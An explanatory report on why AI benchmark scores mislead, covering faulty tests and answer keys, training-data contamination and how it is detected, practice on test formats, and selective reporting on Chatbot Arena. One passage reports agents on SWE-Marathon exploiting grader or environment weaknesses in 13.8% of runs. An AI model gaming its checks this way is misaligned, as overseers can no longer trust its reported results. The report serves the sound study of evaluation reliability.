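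An unfair task can also be solvable, because a good model may guess an unstated requirement from the surrounding code or remember the original fix. It may also look the fix up, as Sun, Kwon and colleagues saw GPT-5.6-sol do on SWE-Bench Pro when the project's history was available. The score of 80.3% therefore includes some credit that the model did not earn, while some of the failures may have been correct solutions. Readers cannot tell from the published figures which effect is larger.

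### Credit for wrong or missing work

Several teams have measured how much bad code SWE-bench's tests accept. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarises two earlier studies. In one, researchers read 251 patches (proposed code changes) from an agent built on GPT-4 and found that 12.75% were wrong but had passed. In the other, which covered three systems on SWE-bench Verified, 7.8% of passing patches were wrong.

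Other teams wrote more tests and reran the old patches. *UTBoost* (2025) reports 169 wrong patches that had counted as successes on SWE-bench Verified. Correcting the results changed 11 of the 45 positions on the leaderboard. *SWE-ABS* (2026) used tougher tests and rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches (19.8%). The top entry, which had scored 78.8%, fell to fifth place.

These rates come from different sets of patches, but they suggest that more thorough testing finds more false passes. Stricter tests can also be faulty, however. The *SWE-ABS* team had to repair its new tests for 53 tasks because they were overfitted, meaning too closely tied to particular solutions, which is much the same fault OpenAI found in the original tests.

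Agents sometimes try to get credit without doing the task by exploiting a weakness in the grader or in their computer environment. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of 20 very long programming tasks, reports such attempts in 13.8% of runs. Fewer runs may have earned false credit, since an attempt can fail.

### FrontierMath's answer key

Errors in an answer key for hard mathematics mostly make models look less capable than they are. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original problems that Epoch AI developed with expert mathematicians and funding from OpenAI. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a large whole number or a complicated exact expression, and the grader checks the result. A model is very unlikely to guess such an answer and about as unlikely to match a wrong key, so a problem with a wrong key almost always counts as a failure.

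When FrontierMath was first released, Epoch AI estimated that 7% of its problems were faulty. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) allowed for 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human experts had checked them, the total was 42%. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the new version corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12.

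Models were sometimes marked wrong for correct answers. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a public problem that was worded incorrectly, and several models had correctly answered the question as written. In another case the grader was faulty, and five versions of OpenAI's models had solved the problem.

Epoch AI found that models generally scored higher on the corrected version of FrontierMath, while their ranking stayed similar. On the old version, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3, the main set, and 38% on Tier 4, the hardest problems, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4 of the corrected version. Fable 5 was also a newer and stronger model, so the corrections account for only part of the difference.

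Some models have only an old score. To use those scores in its combined index of AI ability, Epoch AI rescales them so that random guessing counts as 0 and the highest achievable score counts as 1. As a formula:

adjusted score = (s − g) / (1 − e − g)

Here, s is the reported score, g is the score from random guessing, and e is the share of faulty questions. For FrontierMath, g is about zero, and Epoch AI puts e at 43% for Tiers 1–3 and 40% for Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro's score rises from 50% to 88% on Tiers 1–3 and from 38% to 63% on Tier 4.

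The formula assumes that models never get credit on faulty questions. This is reasonable for FrontierMath but clearly wrong for SWE-Bench Pro, where the formula would adjust a score of 80.3% with 30% of tasks broken to 115%.

FrontierMath's errors also change the meaning of an earlier result. In October 2025, Epoch AI pooled more than 100 runs of many models and found that 57% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 had been solved in at least one run. It concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably out of reach for the models of the time. But with an error rate of 43%, only about 57% of the problems were sound. The match may be a coincidence, since a model can sometimes solve a flawed problem. Still, many of the problems that seemed too hard were probably flawed.

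### Physics problems and their solutions

Physics answers are often formulas, which can be written in many equivalent forms. One problem in a test called PHYBench asks for the tension in a rope around three balls that support a fourth, where each ball has weight P. GPT-5.6-sol answered P/(3√6). The key gives (√6/18)P, which is the same quantity, but the grading program compared how the two expressions were written and gave no credit.

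For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review six benchmarks, including PHYBench. They traced 308 errors, attributing 194 to the questions or reference answers, 95 to the grading and 19 to the model. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions, GPT-5.6-sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the review.

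That increase is less impressive than it looks, because it came from shortening the test. The physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-sol had failed in every attempt, and they removed 86 of the 202 questions as defective. The model answered about 96 questions correctly per run before the review and about 91 afterwards. Removing those questions may well have been right, but the physicists never looked for defective questions on which the model had received credit.

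Ansari and colleagues have better evidence from CMT-Benchmark, a test on the theory of solids and liquids. They reviewed all 50 questions, repaired 29, dropped one and kept the same grading method. GPT-5.6-sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. The repairs often added a missing assumption, which could have made some questions easier, but without the repairs the model could not have known which assumption the question's author had in mind.

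A model's answers can even expose mistakes made by the people testing it. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (October 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. The researchers added specific values to the problems so that each answer was a number or a series of numbers, which avoided the trouble with equivalent formulas.

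With web search allowed, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems. Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several more of its answers wrong. They then consulted the specialists who had written those problems, who found subtle errors in their own solutions and confirmed that GPT-6 Astra's answers were correct. Without that check, readers would have mistaken errors in the answer key for limits of the model.

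The one remaining failure is also weak evidence of a limit. None of the five agents found an equation that would produce a given curve, but the intended solution relies on a loose reading of some terms in the question. Two other problems did not fully specify their conventions, so the answer key includes an answer for each convention the agents used.

This kind of correction works only when the model's answer differs from the key. If GPT-6 Astra made the same mistake as the specialist, it would have received credit and nobody would have had a reason to recheck the key. Some of the specialists had used AI tools to solve their own problems, which makes a shared mistake somewhat more likely.

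### Finding bad questions from the pattern of answers

Checking every question by hand takes a lot of expert time. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, developed a way to find suspicious questions from the results of many models. If a benchmark measures a single ability, a model that does well overall should also be more likely to get any particular question right. A common formula for this, the Rasch model, gives the chance of a correct answer as:

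p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − z)))

In this formula, θ is the model's ability and z is the question's difficulty. Raising θ raises p for every question, so success on a question should correlate positively with the total score. A negative correlation is a warning sign. For example, suppose that five models score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 on a test:

| Question | Models marked correct | Correlation with total score |
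|---|---|---|
| Hard but sound | 80 and 90 | +0.87 |
| Wrong answer key | 50 and 60 | −0.87 |
| Missed by every model | None | Cannot be calculated |

Truong and colleagues combine this correlation with two measures of how well results on one question match results on the others. They tried the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in which other researchers had already marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid. The method found the bad questions faster than simpler methods, such as looking for questions on which the models disagree. Across nine benchmarks, experts confirmed flaws in up to 84% of the questions it flagged. A language model can review the flagged questions first, so the experts have less to read.

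Some of the flaws were trivial. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) describes a question whose answer was "$5", for which the grader rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00". Small faults can still change a ranking. DeepSeek-R1 scored third-lowest among the models compared on GSM8K but rose to second place after the bad questions were corrected.

The method can also flag a sound question, because on a benchmark that mixes several skills, a question about an unusual one may correlate negatively with the total score. It cannot detect a wrong key on a question that every model fails, because the scores don't vary. A wrong key on such a question is also the easiest to mistake for the limit of what AI can do. Epoch AI found such errors in FrontierMath by having AI models, and then people, check the problems directly.

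## Test questions in the training data

Even with a correct answer key, a score can mislead if the model has already trained on the questions. This contamination takes several forms, and people often confuse it with ordinary practice. Suppose a benchmark asks, "A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each. How many rolls are there?" The training data might contain:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact copy | The same question, word for word |
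| Paraphrase | "Each of 4 trays holds 12 rolls. What is the total?" |
| Leaked answer | A page from the answer key that gives 48 for this question |
| Practice on similar tasks | Thousands of other arithmetic problems with solutions |

The first three are contamination. Practice on similar tasks is legitimate, although it can also distort comparisons between models.

*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways test questions can get into training data. Developers may copy the benchmark from a public website. The benchmark may itself draw on public material, such as Wikipedia, that developers also use. Or researchers may send the questions to a hosted model, whose owner stores them and later trains on them. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of how AI agents exploit shortcuts, adds a fourth way, through training datasets derived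 from a benchmark.

### How much a leak adds

A simple formula shows the effect of contamination on a score:

score = (1 − c)a0 + c·a1

Here, c is the share of test questions that the model saw in training, a0 is its accuracy on unseen questions and a1 is its accuracy on seen ones. If the model saw 20% of the questions and gets 60% of unseen and 95% of seen questions right, it scores 67%, which is 7 points higher than it would score without the leak. For a stronger model that gets 94% of unseen and 98% of seen questions right, the same leak would add only 0.8 points.

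Removing the leaked questions does not always recover the true score. Suppose a test has 50 easy questions, of which a model can solve 90%, and 50 hard ones, of which it can solve 30%. Its true score is 60%. If 20 of the hard questions leak and the model gets 95% of those right, it scores 73%. Dropping the leaked questions leaves 50 easy questions and only 30 hard ones, on which the model scores 67.5%.

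A model's accuracy on test questions in its training data depends heavily on how often they appear there. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the test set from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Up to ten copies barely changed the scores, but about 100 copies raised them to near the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the scores fell to roughly zero, so the models had memorized the solutions without learning the mathematics.

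These models were too small to solve such problems on their own, and a stronger model might learn something more general from the same copies. The thresholds may also differ for larger models. In the experiment, larger models gained more from a given number of copies, and training on more fresh text weakened the effect.

### Searching the training data

The main ways of detecting contamination need different kinds of access:

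| Method | What the tester needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | The training data | Misses paraphrases |
| Marker strings | A marker in every copy of the test | Copies often lack the marker |
| Memory probes | The model's replies, and for some probes its probabilities | Miss questions that appeared only a few times |
| Questions written after the training cutoff | The cutoff date and a supply of new questions | New questions may be harder or easier |
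| Rewritten questions | The original questions | Rewriting may change the difficulty |

A developer can search its own training data for long sequences of words that also appear in the test. *HRM-Text* (2026), a report on two small language models, describes such a search, using sequences of 13 and 20 tokens. The developers labelled a question "clean" if less than 20% of it matched and "dirty" if at least 80% did, then compared scores on the two groups. The larger model may have gained slightly from contamination on DROP, a reading test, but it still scored 81.1 on the 5,904 clean questions.

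Because paraphrases share few word sequences with the original, some developers also compare meaning. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and tasks with similar content. This sort of check covers only the data that the developer compares, so if it is limited to later training tasks, the model's original pretraining text may still contain copies of test items.

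Marker strings, often called canary strings, make the search easier. BIG-bench's files include a unique string so that developers can filter out any document containing it. A model that reproduces the string has probably trained on some of those files. But as Zhang, Klyman and colleagues point out, people may copy the questions without the string, or quote the string in a document that contains no questions.

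### Probing a closed model

Outsiders who can't see the training data have to look for signs of memorization in the model's behaviour. They can give the model the start of a test question and see whether it completes the text word for word. If it reproduces a long and unusual passage, that is strong evidence of memorization. For example, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix from SWE-bench Verified when given only the task's number.

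Another test is to hide one option of a multiple-choice question and have the model supply it. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all guessed the missing option correctly more often on existing benchmarks than on newly written questions. They also guessed some options correctly on the new questions, perhaps because the other options followed a pattern. A correct guess is therefore weaker evidence that a question was in the training data than a reproduced passage is.

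A more rigorous test uses the order of the questions. If the order in a benchmark's file is arbitrary, a model that has never trained on the file is no more likely to give that order the highest probability than any other. A researcher can compare the probability of the published order with those of 99 random shuffles. Without contamination, the published order has only a 1-in-100 chance of having the highest probability. This test requires the model's probabilities for text that the researcher chooses, which closed models no longer provide.

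A negative result from a memory probe says much less than a positive one. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, tested probes on a language model with 8 billion parameters whose developers had deliberately added known numbers of copies of test questions to its training data. One of the simplest probes checks how probable the model finds the question's text. This table shows how often it ranked a seen question above an unseen one, where chance is 50%:

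| Copies in training | WinoGrande | MMLU | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 53% | 55% |
| 16 | 69% | 72% | 72% |
| 64 or 256 | 99.5% | 100% | 99.7% |

Questions that appeared once left almost nothing for the probes to detect. Even comparing the model with an otherwise identical one that had not trained on the added questions gave results of only 53% to 56% for these questions.

A probe may also find nothing for other reasons. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) notes that some services filter out replies that closely match the training data, and that training on a question can improve a model's answer without enabling it to recite the question. A developer could also train a model not to reveal its data. An outsider can therefore sometimes prove that a closed model trained on particular test questions, but cannot rule it out. Even proof that some questions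 leaked does not establish the share c, which is needed to calculate how many points the leak added.

New questions avoid some of these problems. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues cite a check in which GPT-4 solved all ten of the older programming problems from the contest site Codeforces and none of the recent ones. Differences in difficulty could explain part of this gap, though probably not all of it. Once a developer trains a model on later text, that model may also have seen the new questions.

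Rewritten questions do not depend on a date, but a careless rewrite can make a question harder. For instance, larger numbers can cause arithmetic errors even when the reasoning is the same.

### Planting questions on purpose

Developers could measure contamination much better than outsiders can. Wei, Li and colleagues suggest "spiking" the training data, which means adding a random selection of test questions a known number of times. The developer can then see how a memory probe responds to questions that were definitely in the data, and use this to correct the score:

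corrected score = average of [q·p + (1 − q)·y]

For each question, y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 otherwise, q is the estimated probability that the question leaked, and p is the estimated probability that the model would have answered correctly without a leak. A correct answer with q = 0.9 and p = 0.4 would count as 0.46 instead of 1.

The researchers needed only about ten planted examples to calibrate the memory probe, but far more data to estimate p. The correction is also unreliable for questions that appeared only once, where the probes barely work.

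### Questions that researchers leaked themselves

Researchers have sometimes given test questions to the companies whose models they were studying. Balloccu and colleagues reviewed 255 papers from the first year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and found 212 that had tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In 90 of these, the researchers had used ChatGPT's web interface. OpenAI's policy at the time allowed it to train on conversations there, but not on data sent through its paid API.

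Those 90 papers exposed about 4.7 million examples from 263 datasets, according to Balloccu and colleagues. Some teams had included the correct answers. The total is an estimate, partly because the reviewers assumed a team had used a whole dataset unless its paper mentioned a smaller sample. It is also uncertain whether OpenAI trained on any of this material. The practice declined quickly after OpenAI opened the paid interface in March 2023, although some teams were still using the website that September.

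Few developers told the public how much test material was in their models' training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues looked at the main models of 30 developers as of September 2024 and found adequate information for nine. Four of the nine had open training data. The developers of the other five, which included OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2, had published an analysis or described how they filtered out test questions. The researchers counted any reasonably specific disclosure as adequate, without judging whether the method was good.

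In December 2025, the Foundation Model Transparency Index found that none of its 13 companies disclosed this overlap for their main models. The 13 included OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, which had reported it before and appear to have stopped. However, the two surveys used different standards and covered different companies, so their results of nine out of 30 and zero out of 13 can't be compared to measure a trend. Some developers of smaller models still publish the details, as the checks for *HRM-Text* show.

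### Fresh tests modelled on old ones

A model that owes most of its score to contamination should do much worse on new questions of the same kind. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems modelled on the popular school mathematics benchmark GSM8K.

The team tried to make GSM1k as hard as GSM8K. Human writers produced problems with a similar number of steps, and the team then selected problems so that the sizes of the answers also matched. When people tried to pick out one GSM1k problem mixed with four GSM8K problems, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may have been slightly easier.

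Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size, and models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops. This suggests that they had memorized part of GSM8K. But even these models could solve new problems. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6%, but it solved more than half of GSM1k.

The scores of the strongest models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, fell little or not at all. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have become good enough at arithmetic that a leak made no difference. Zhang, Da and colleagues favour the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. The formula for contamination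 also supports this explanation, since a leak can raise the score only slightly when a0 is close to 100%.

GSM1k covers only easy mathematics, and the models tested are from 2024. More recently, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the physics problems in *TheoPhysEval*, which were unpublished and so very unlikely to have been in its training data.

Comparing a model's scores on GSM8K and a closely matched test like GSM1k can reveal memorized questions, but not an advantage from practice. A model trained on thousands of GSM8K-style problems will be equally well prepared for both tests.

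### Practising for the test

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studies what happens when developers prepare a model for the kind of task in a benchmark without using its questions. For example, a developer may add question-and-answer exercises to the pretraining text, or choose the mix of text that produces the best benchmark scores. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers do this deliberately by selecting pretraining documents for their similarity to benchmark examples.

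This is not cheating, and it may produce a more useful model. But it makes a comparison unfair if one model has practised the format and another has not. To measure the effect, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 open-weight base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided the models at November 2023, around the time when developers' reports began to mention this kind of preparation, and fitted this formula:

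accuracy = r + α·max(0, log C − k) + θN

In the formula, r is the score from random guessing, C is the compute used in pretraining, k is the point at which accuracy starts to rise above guessing, and α is how fast it then rises. N is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at the same compute.

The newer models led by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same additional training, using about 100,000 mostly multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

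The researchers also created the gap on purpose by giving this practice to some copies of the older models and not to others. The practised copies gained 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. Giving all the copies the same practice removed the difference.

Another experiment separates the effect of practice from that of memorized questions. Researchers usually score two tests, ARC and HellaSwag, by checking which answer's text the model assigns the highest probability. The newer models had no significant advantage under this method. When the researchers presented the same questions with lettered options, as in MMLU, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Memorized questions don't explain this lead well, because it appeared only when the format changed. The newer models were better at choosing a letter, and some of their lead on MMLU probably came from the same skill.

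The effect can reverse a judgment about a whole family of models. Before the extra training, Pythia models did no better than guessing on either test, while Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than both Pythia and Llama 2. After the extra training, all three families improved with compute in much the same way.

A lack of practice can also make an ability seem to emerge suddenly with scale. Among the older models, MMLU scores rose above guessing at about 10^22 operations of training compute. After practice on 64,000 examples, the rise began at about 6 × 10^20, and scores grew more steadily with compute. A gradual scoring rule had not removed the jump. The smaller models seem to have already had some of the relevant knowledge, but not the skill to answer in the required format.

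### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organizers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes adopted it. The researchers likewise suggest that testers give every model the same practice before a test.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this with 61 open-weight models and 24 benchmarks. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how closely each pair of benchmarks agreed on the ranking of models. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs. Ignoring ties, this means the average pair went from agreeing on about 76% of model comparisons to about 88%.

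This is useful for choosing a model to train further, because it makes the ranking on one task a better guide to the ranking on another, but it is less useful for choosing a model to use as it is. The study had to leave out benchmarks with fewer than 1,000 training examples and some others on which the practice did not work well. It tested no model with more than 14 billion parameters.

In Wang and Heckel (2026), *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, one small model's accuracy on the mathematics test MATH500 varied by more than 16 points depending on which 1,000 practice examples the researchers used. Their alternative uses reinforcement learning and needs only one question with a known answer, to teach the model the format. The model then practises on the test questions without the answer key. It answers each question several times, and the training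 procedure rewards the most common answer.

This raises a worry about training on the test. To check, Wang and Heckel trained the models on half of the MATH500 questions and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same, so the models had not just adapted to the questions they were trained on.

Wang and Heckel then compared the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other teams had trained to reason better. In the published results, those versions scored 27 points higher on average. After equal practice, the lead almost disappeared, but versions trained on the outputs of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage.

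They conclude that many reported improvements in reasoning were really improvements in familiarity with the task. The evidence for a large effect is good, but "familiarity" may be too narrow a description. Rewarding the most common answer teaches a model to give in one attempt the answer it would otherwise reach by majority vote. That could make its reasoning more reliable as well as teach it the format. If so, the other teams' training had produced a real improvement, which the base model then matched.

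A model can also score below its ability for lack of practice. On a test of diagnosing patients from hospital records, base models scored poorly at first but were about as accurate as doctors after the same procedure.

Giving every model the same practice before a test does not reliably correct for contamination, because a model that has memorized the answers may keep its advantage. Testers would also have to train the models to give them this practice, which they usually cannot do with closed models.

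### Do private tests last longer?

Keeping a test private makes it much harder for developers to train on its questions, by accident or otherwise. If leaks were the main reason that models reach the top of benchmarks so quickly, private tests should stay useful longer. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference in 60 benchmarks. They treated a benchmark as saturated when random error could account for the gaps between its top five scores. By this measure, 29 of the 60 were highly saturated, and private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones.

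This is some evidence against blaming leaks for everything, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so even a large benefit from secrecy could have gone unnoticed. Private questions can also leak when a tester sends them to a company's servers. The GSM1k study had to do this to test closed models, so it held back a few extra problems in case the others leaked.

The count of saturated benchmarks also depends on a choice in the method. Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation with this index:

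S = exp(−(gap / standard error)²)

The gap is the difference between the first and fifth scores. To stop very large tests from dominating the results, they calculated the standard error as if a test with n questions had only √n. For a test of 400 questions with a top score of 90% and a fifth score of 85%, the index is 0.79, which counts as high saturation. With the ordinary standard error, it would be about 0.01. The order of the benchmarks from least to most saturated changed little under different settings, so this choice affects the comparison between public and private tests less than it affects the total of 29.

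A benchmark's age and number of questions predicted saturation better than whether it was private. Tests with more questions were less saturated. Older tests tended to be more saturated, though the trend with age alone was not statistically significant. Developers may have tuned their models to the older formats, which can happen without any leak. Models may also have become good at the tasks, in which case the best ones would all score near the top on private tests as well as public ones.

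## Choosing which results to report

A company can publish only accurate scores and still mislead readers, because it decides which scores to publish. By the time it launches a model, it may have results from dozens of benchmarks for several versions at different settings. It chooses which benchmarks to include in the announcement, which version to enter on a leaderboard, and which rivals and settings to show.

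Suppose two models are equally good overall, but the gap between their scores varies from test to test with a standard deviation of 4 points. One company runs 30 benchmarks and publishes the 10 on which its model compares best. In the published table, its model will lead by a little over 4 points on average, even though every number is correct.

### Which benchmarks appear in an announcement

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) counted 231 different benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted across 139 model releases in 2025. Of these, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most common, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of release announcements. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%, so two announcements often have few tests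 in common.

Developers also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. Others listed it under reasoning or agents, and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". In 36 cases, ten of them from OpenAI, developers highlighted benchmarks they had wholly or partly created.

Baack and colleagues conclude that highlighted benchmarks work more as "flexible narrative devices" for marketing a model than as standard measurements. They cite Humanity's Last Exam as further evidence. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the benchmark's text-only chemistry and biology questions. More than 60% of the benchmark's appearances in the announcements came after that estimate.

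A less suspicious explanation is that developers drop tests that have become too easy for their models. A benchmark on which every leading model scores 90% does little to distinguish them, and Akhtar and colleagues found many benchmarks that no longer separate the top models. The announcements partly support this. MMLU was the most popular benchmark for fully open models and the sixth most popular for open-weight models, but only the 35th for closed ones, as one would expect if it had become too easy for the strongest models. Developers also highlighted more tests of agents as the year went on, which probably reflects what they were trying to sell.

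Saturation explains why old tests disappear, but not why so many tests have only one user. Two ordinary reasons are that the survey includes models that make images, audio and video, which need their own tests, and that some benchmarks came out too late in the year for many developers to adopt.

The data do not show how often companies leave out a test because their model did badly on it. Baack and colleagues recorded only the scores that companies chose to highlight in a single year, and did not examine system cards. Detecting selective omission would require getting the unpublished scores or running the missing tests. The survey provides good evidence that announcements are hard to compare, but much weaker evidence about why.

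### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

Chatbot Arena, a popular website now called Arena, ranks models by public vote. A user types any question, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie.

A simple win rate would favour models that had faced weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for estimating strength from pairwise contests. On Arena's scale, the probability that model A beats model B is:

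P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two models' ratings. A lead of 20 points means A should win about 53% of the time, and a lead of 100 points means about 64%. The site's software finds the ratings that best fit all the votes. It can compare two models that have never been paired in a vote, as long as votes involving other models link them.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site. They found that developers could test many unreleased variants under codenames and then publish a score only for the one they released.

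The team asked each unnamed model who had made it. Between January and March 2025, they attributed 27 variants to Meta and ten to Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that process images. These counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify their makers. Meta's total may also have been unusually high because the period came just before it released Llama 4.

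### The best of many tries

Testing many variants can raise the published score even if all the variants are equally good. Each rating has some random error because it comes from a limited number of votes. The developer chooses the variant with the highest rating, and that rating is usually too high because of this error.

If n equally good variants have a true rating of μ, and each measured rating has a standard error of σ, then:

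expected highest rating = μ + e_n·σ

Here, e_n is the average value of the largest of n random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It rises quickly at first and then slowly:

| Number of variants (n) | e_n | Expected exaggeration if σ is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22.5 |

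The best of 27 equally good variants should therefore appear about 20 points better than it is. A single variant has a 2.3% chance of scoring at least 20 points too high, but with 27 independent tries, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9772^27, or 46%.

A standard error of 10 points is realistic for a model with relatively few votes. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's model Aya-Vision-8B, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069. Four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of roughly 11 if these were the usual 95% margins. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

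When the variants differ in quality, choosing the highest-rated one yields a better model but also an exaggerated score. Suppose the true ratings of 27 variants and the measurement errors both have a standard deviation of 10 points. The chosen variant will appear about 28 points better than the average variant, and about 14 of those points will be real. A developer has good reason to run such a test, but the score used to choose a variant is a biased estimate of its quality.

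### Unequal access to users' questions

Arena also supplies developers with data useful for training, because a company can keep the questions that the site sends to its server. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. A single Google or OpenAI model took part in as many as 34% of a day's contests, but no model from Reka, a smaller company, took part in more than 3.3%.

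Old questions can help a company prepare for new ones, because users repeat some questions. Of the questions Cohere received from Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

To see how much this data might help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of Arena data in the final stage of training. They compared the copies with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, and had GPT-4o choose the better answers.

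| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues take this as evidence that training on Arena data improves a model's performance on Arena without making it better in general. But the trained models may have become better at answering the kinds of questions people ask chatbots, which multiple-choice exams like MMLU hardly test.

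Singh and colleagues also found that the site had nearly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. A model that is rarely shown keeps a rating based on older questions, which can distort comparisons because users' questions have changed. For example, the share in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. The site had nearly stopped showing 87.8% of open-weight models, compared with 80% of closed ones.

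### Arena's reply and new rules

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any developer could test several variants if there was capacity, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. It also objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so a gain there does not establish a similar gain on Arena. This objection is fair, because training could raise a model's ArenaHard score by more than its Arena rating even though rankings on the two are very similar.

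Part of the dispute about data comes from definitions. LMArena calculated that open models received 40.9% of the leaderboard's data and objected that the paper put the share at 8.8%. In the paper, that figure covers only fully open models. Adding open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

The most important disagreement is about how much private testing raises a score. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect but describe the result inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from LMArena, points out that the result depends on the spread of the simulated scores, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The formula for the best of many tries gives the same answer if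 the standard error is about 5 points. Both sides accept that choosing the best result introduces a bias, but LMArena has the stronger case about its size, which it puts far below 100 points.

LMArena also argued that the bias disappears as people vote on the released model. If a score is 20 points too high and the model then receives as many new votes as it had before, the combined score will be about 10 points too high. But the bias is greatest at launch, when the score gets the most attention.

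LMArena replied that the 17-point gap between the two identical copies is ordinary noise, because their margins of error overlap. That is true, but a company that can pick the higher score benefits from this noise. The software developer Willison complained that LMArena had not addressed his main concern, that companies can test dozens of models and publish only the best result.

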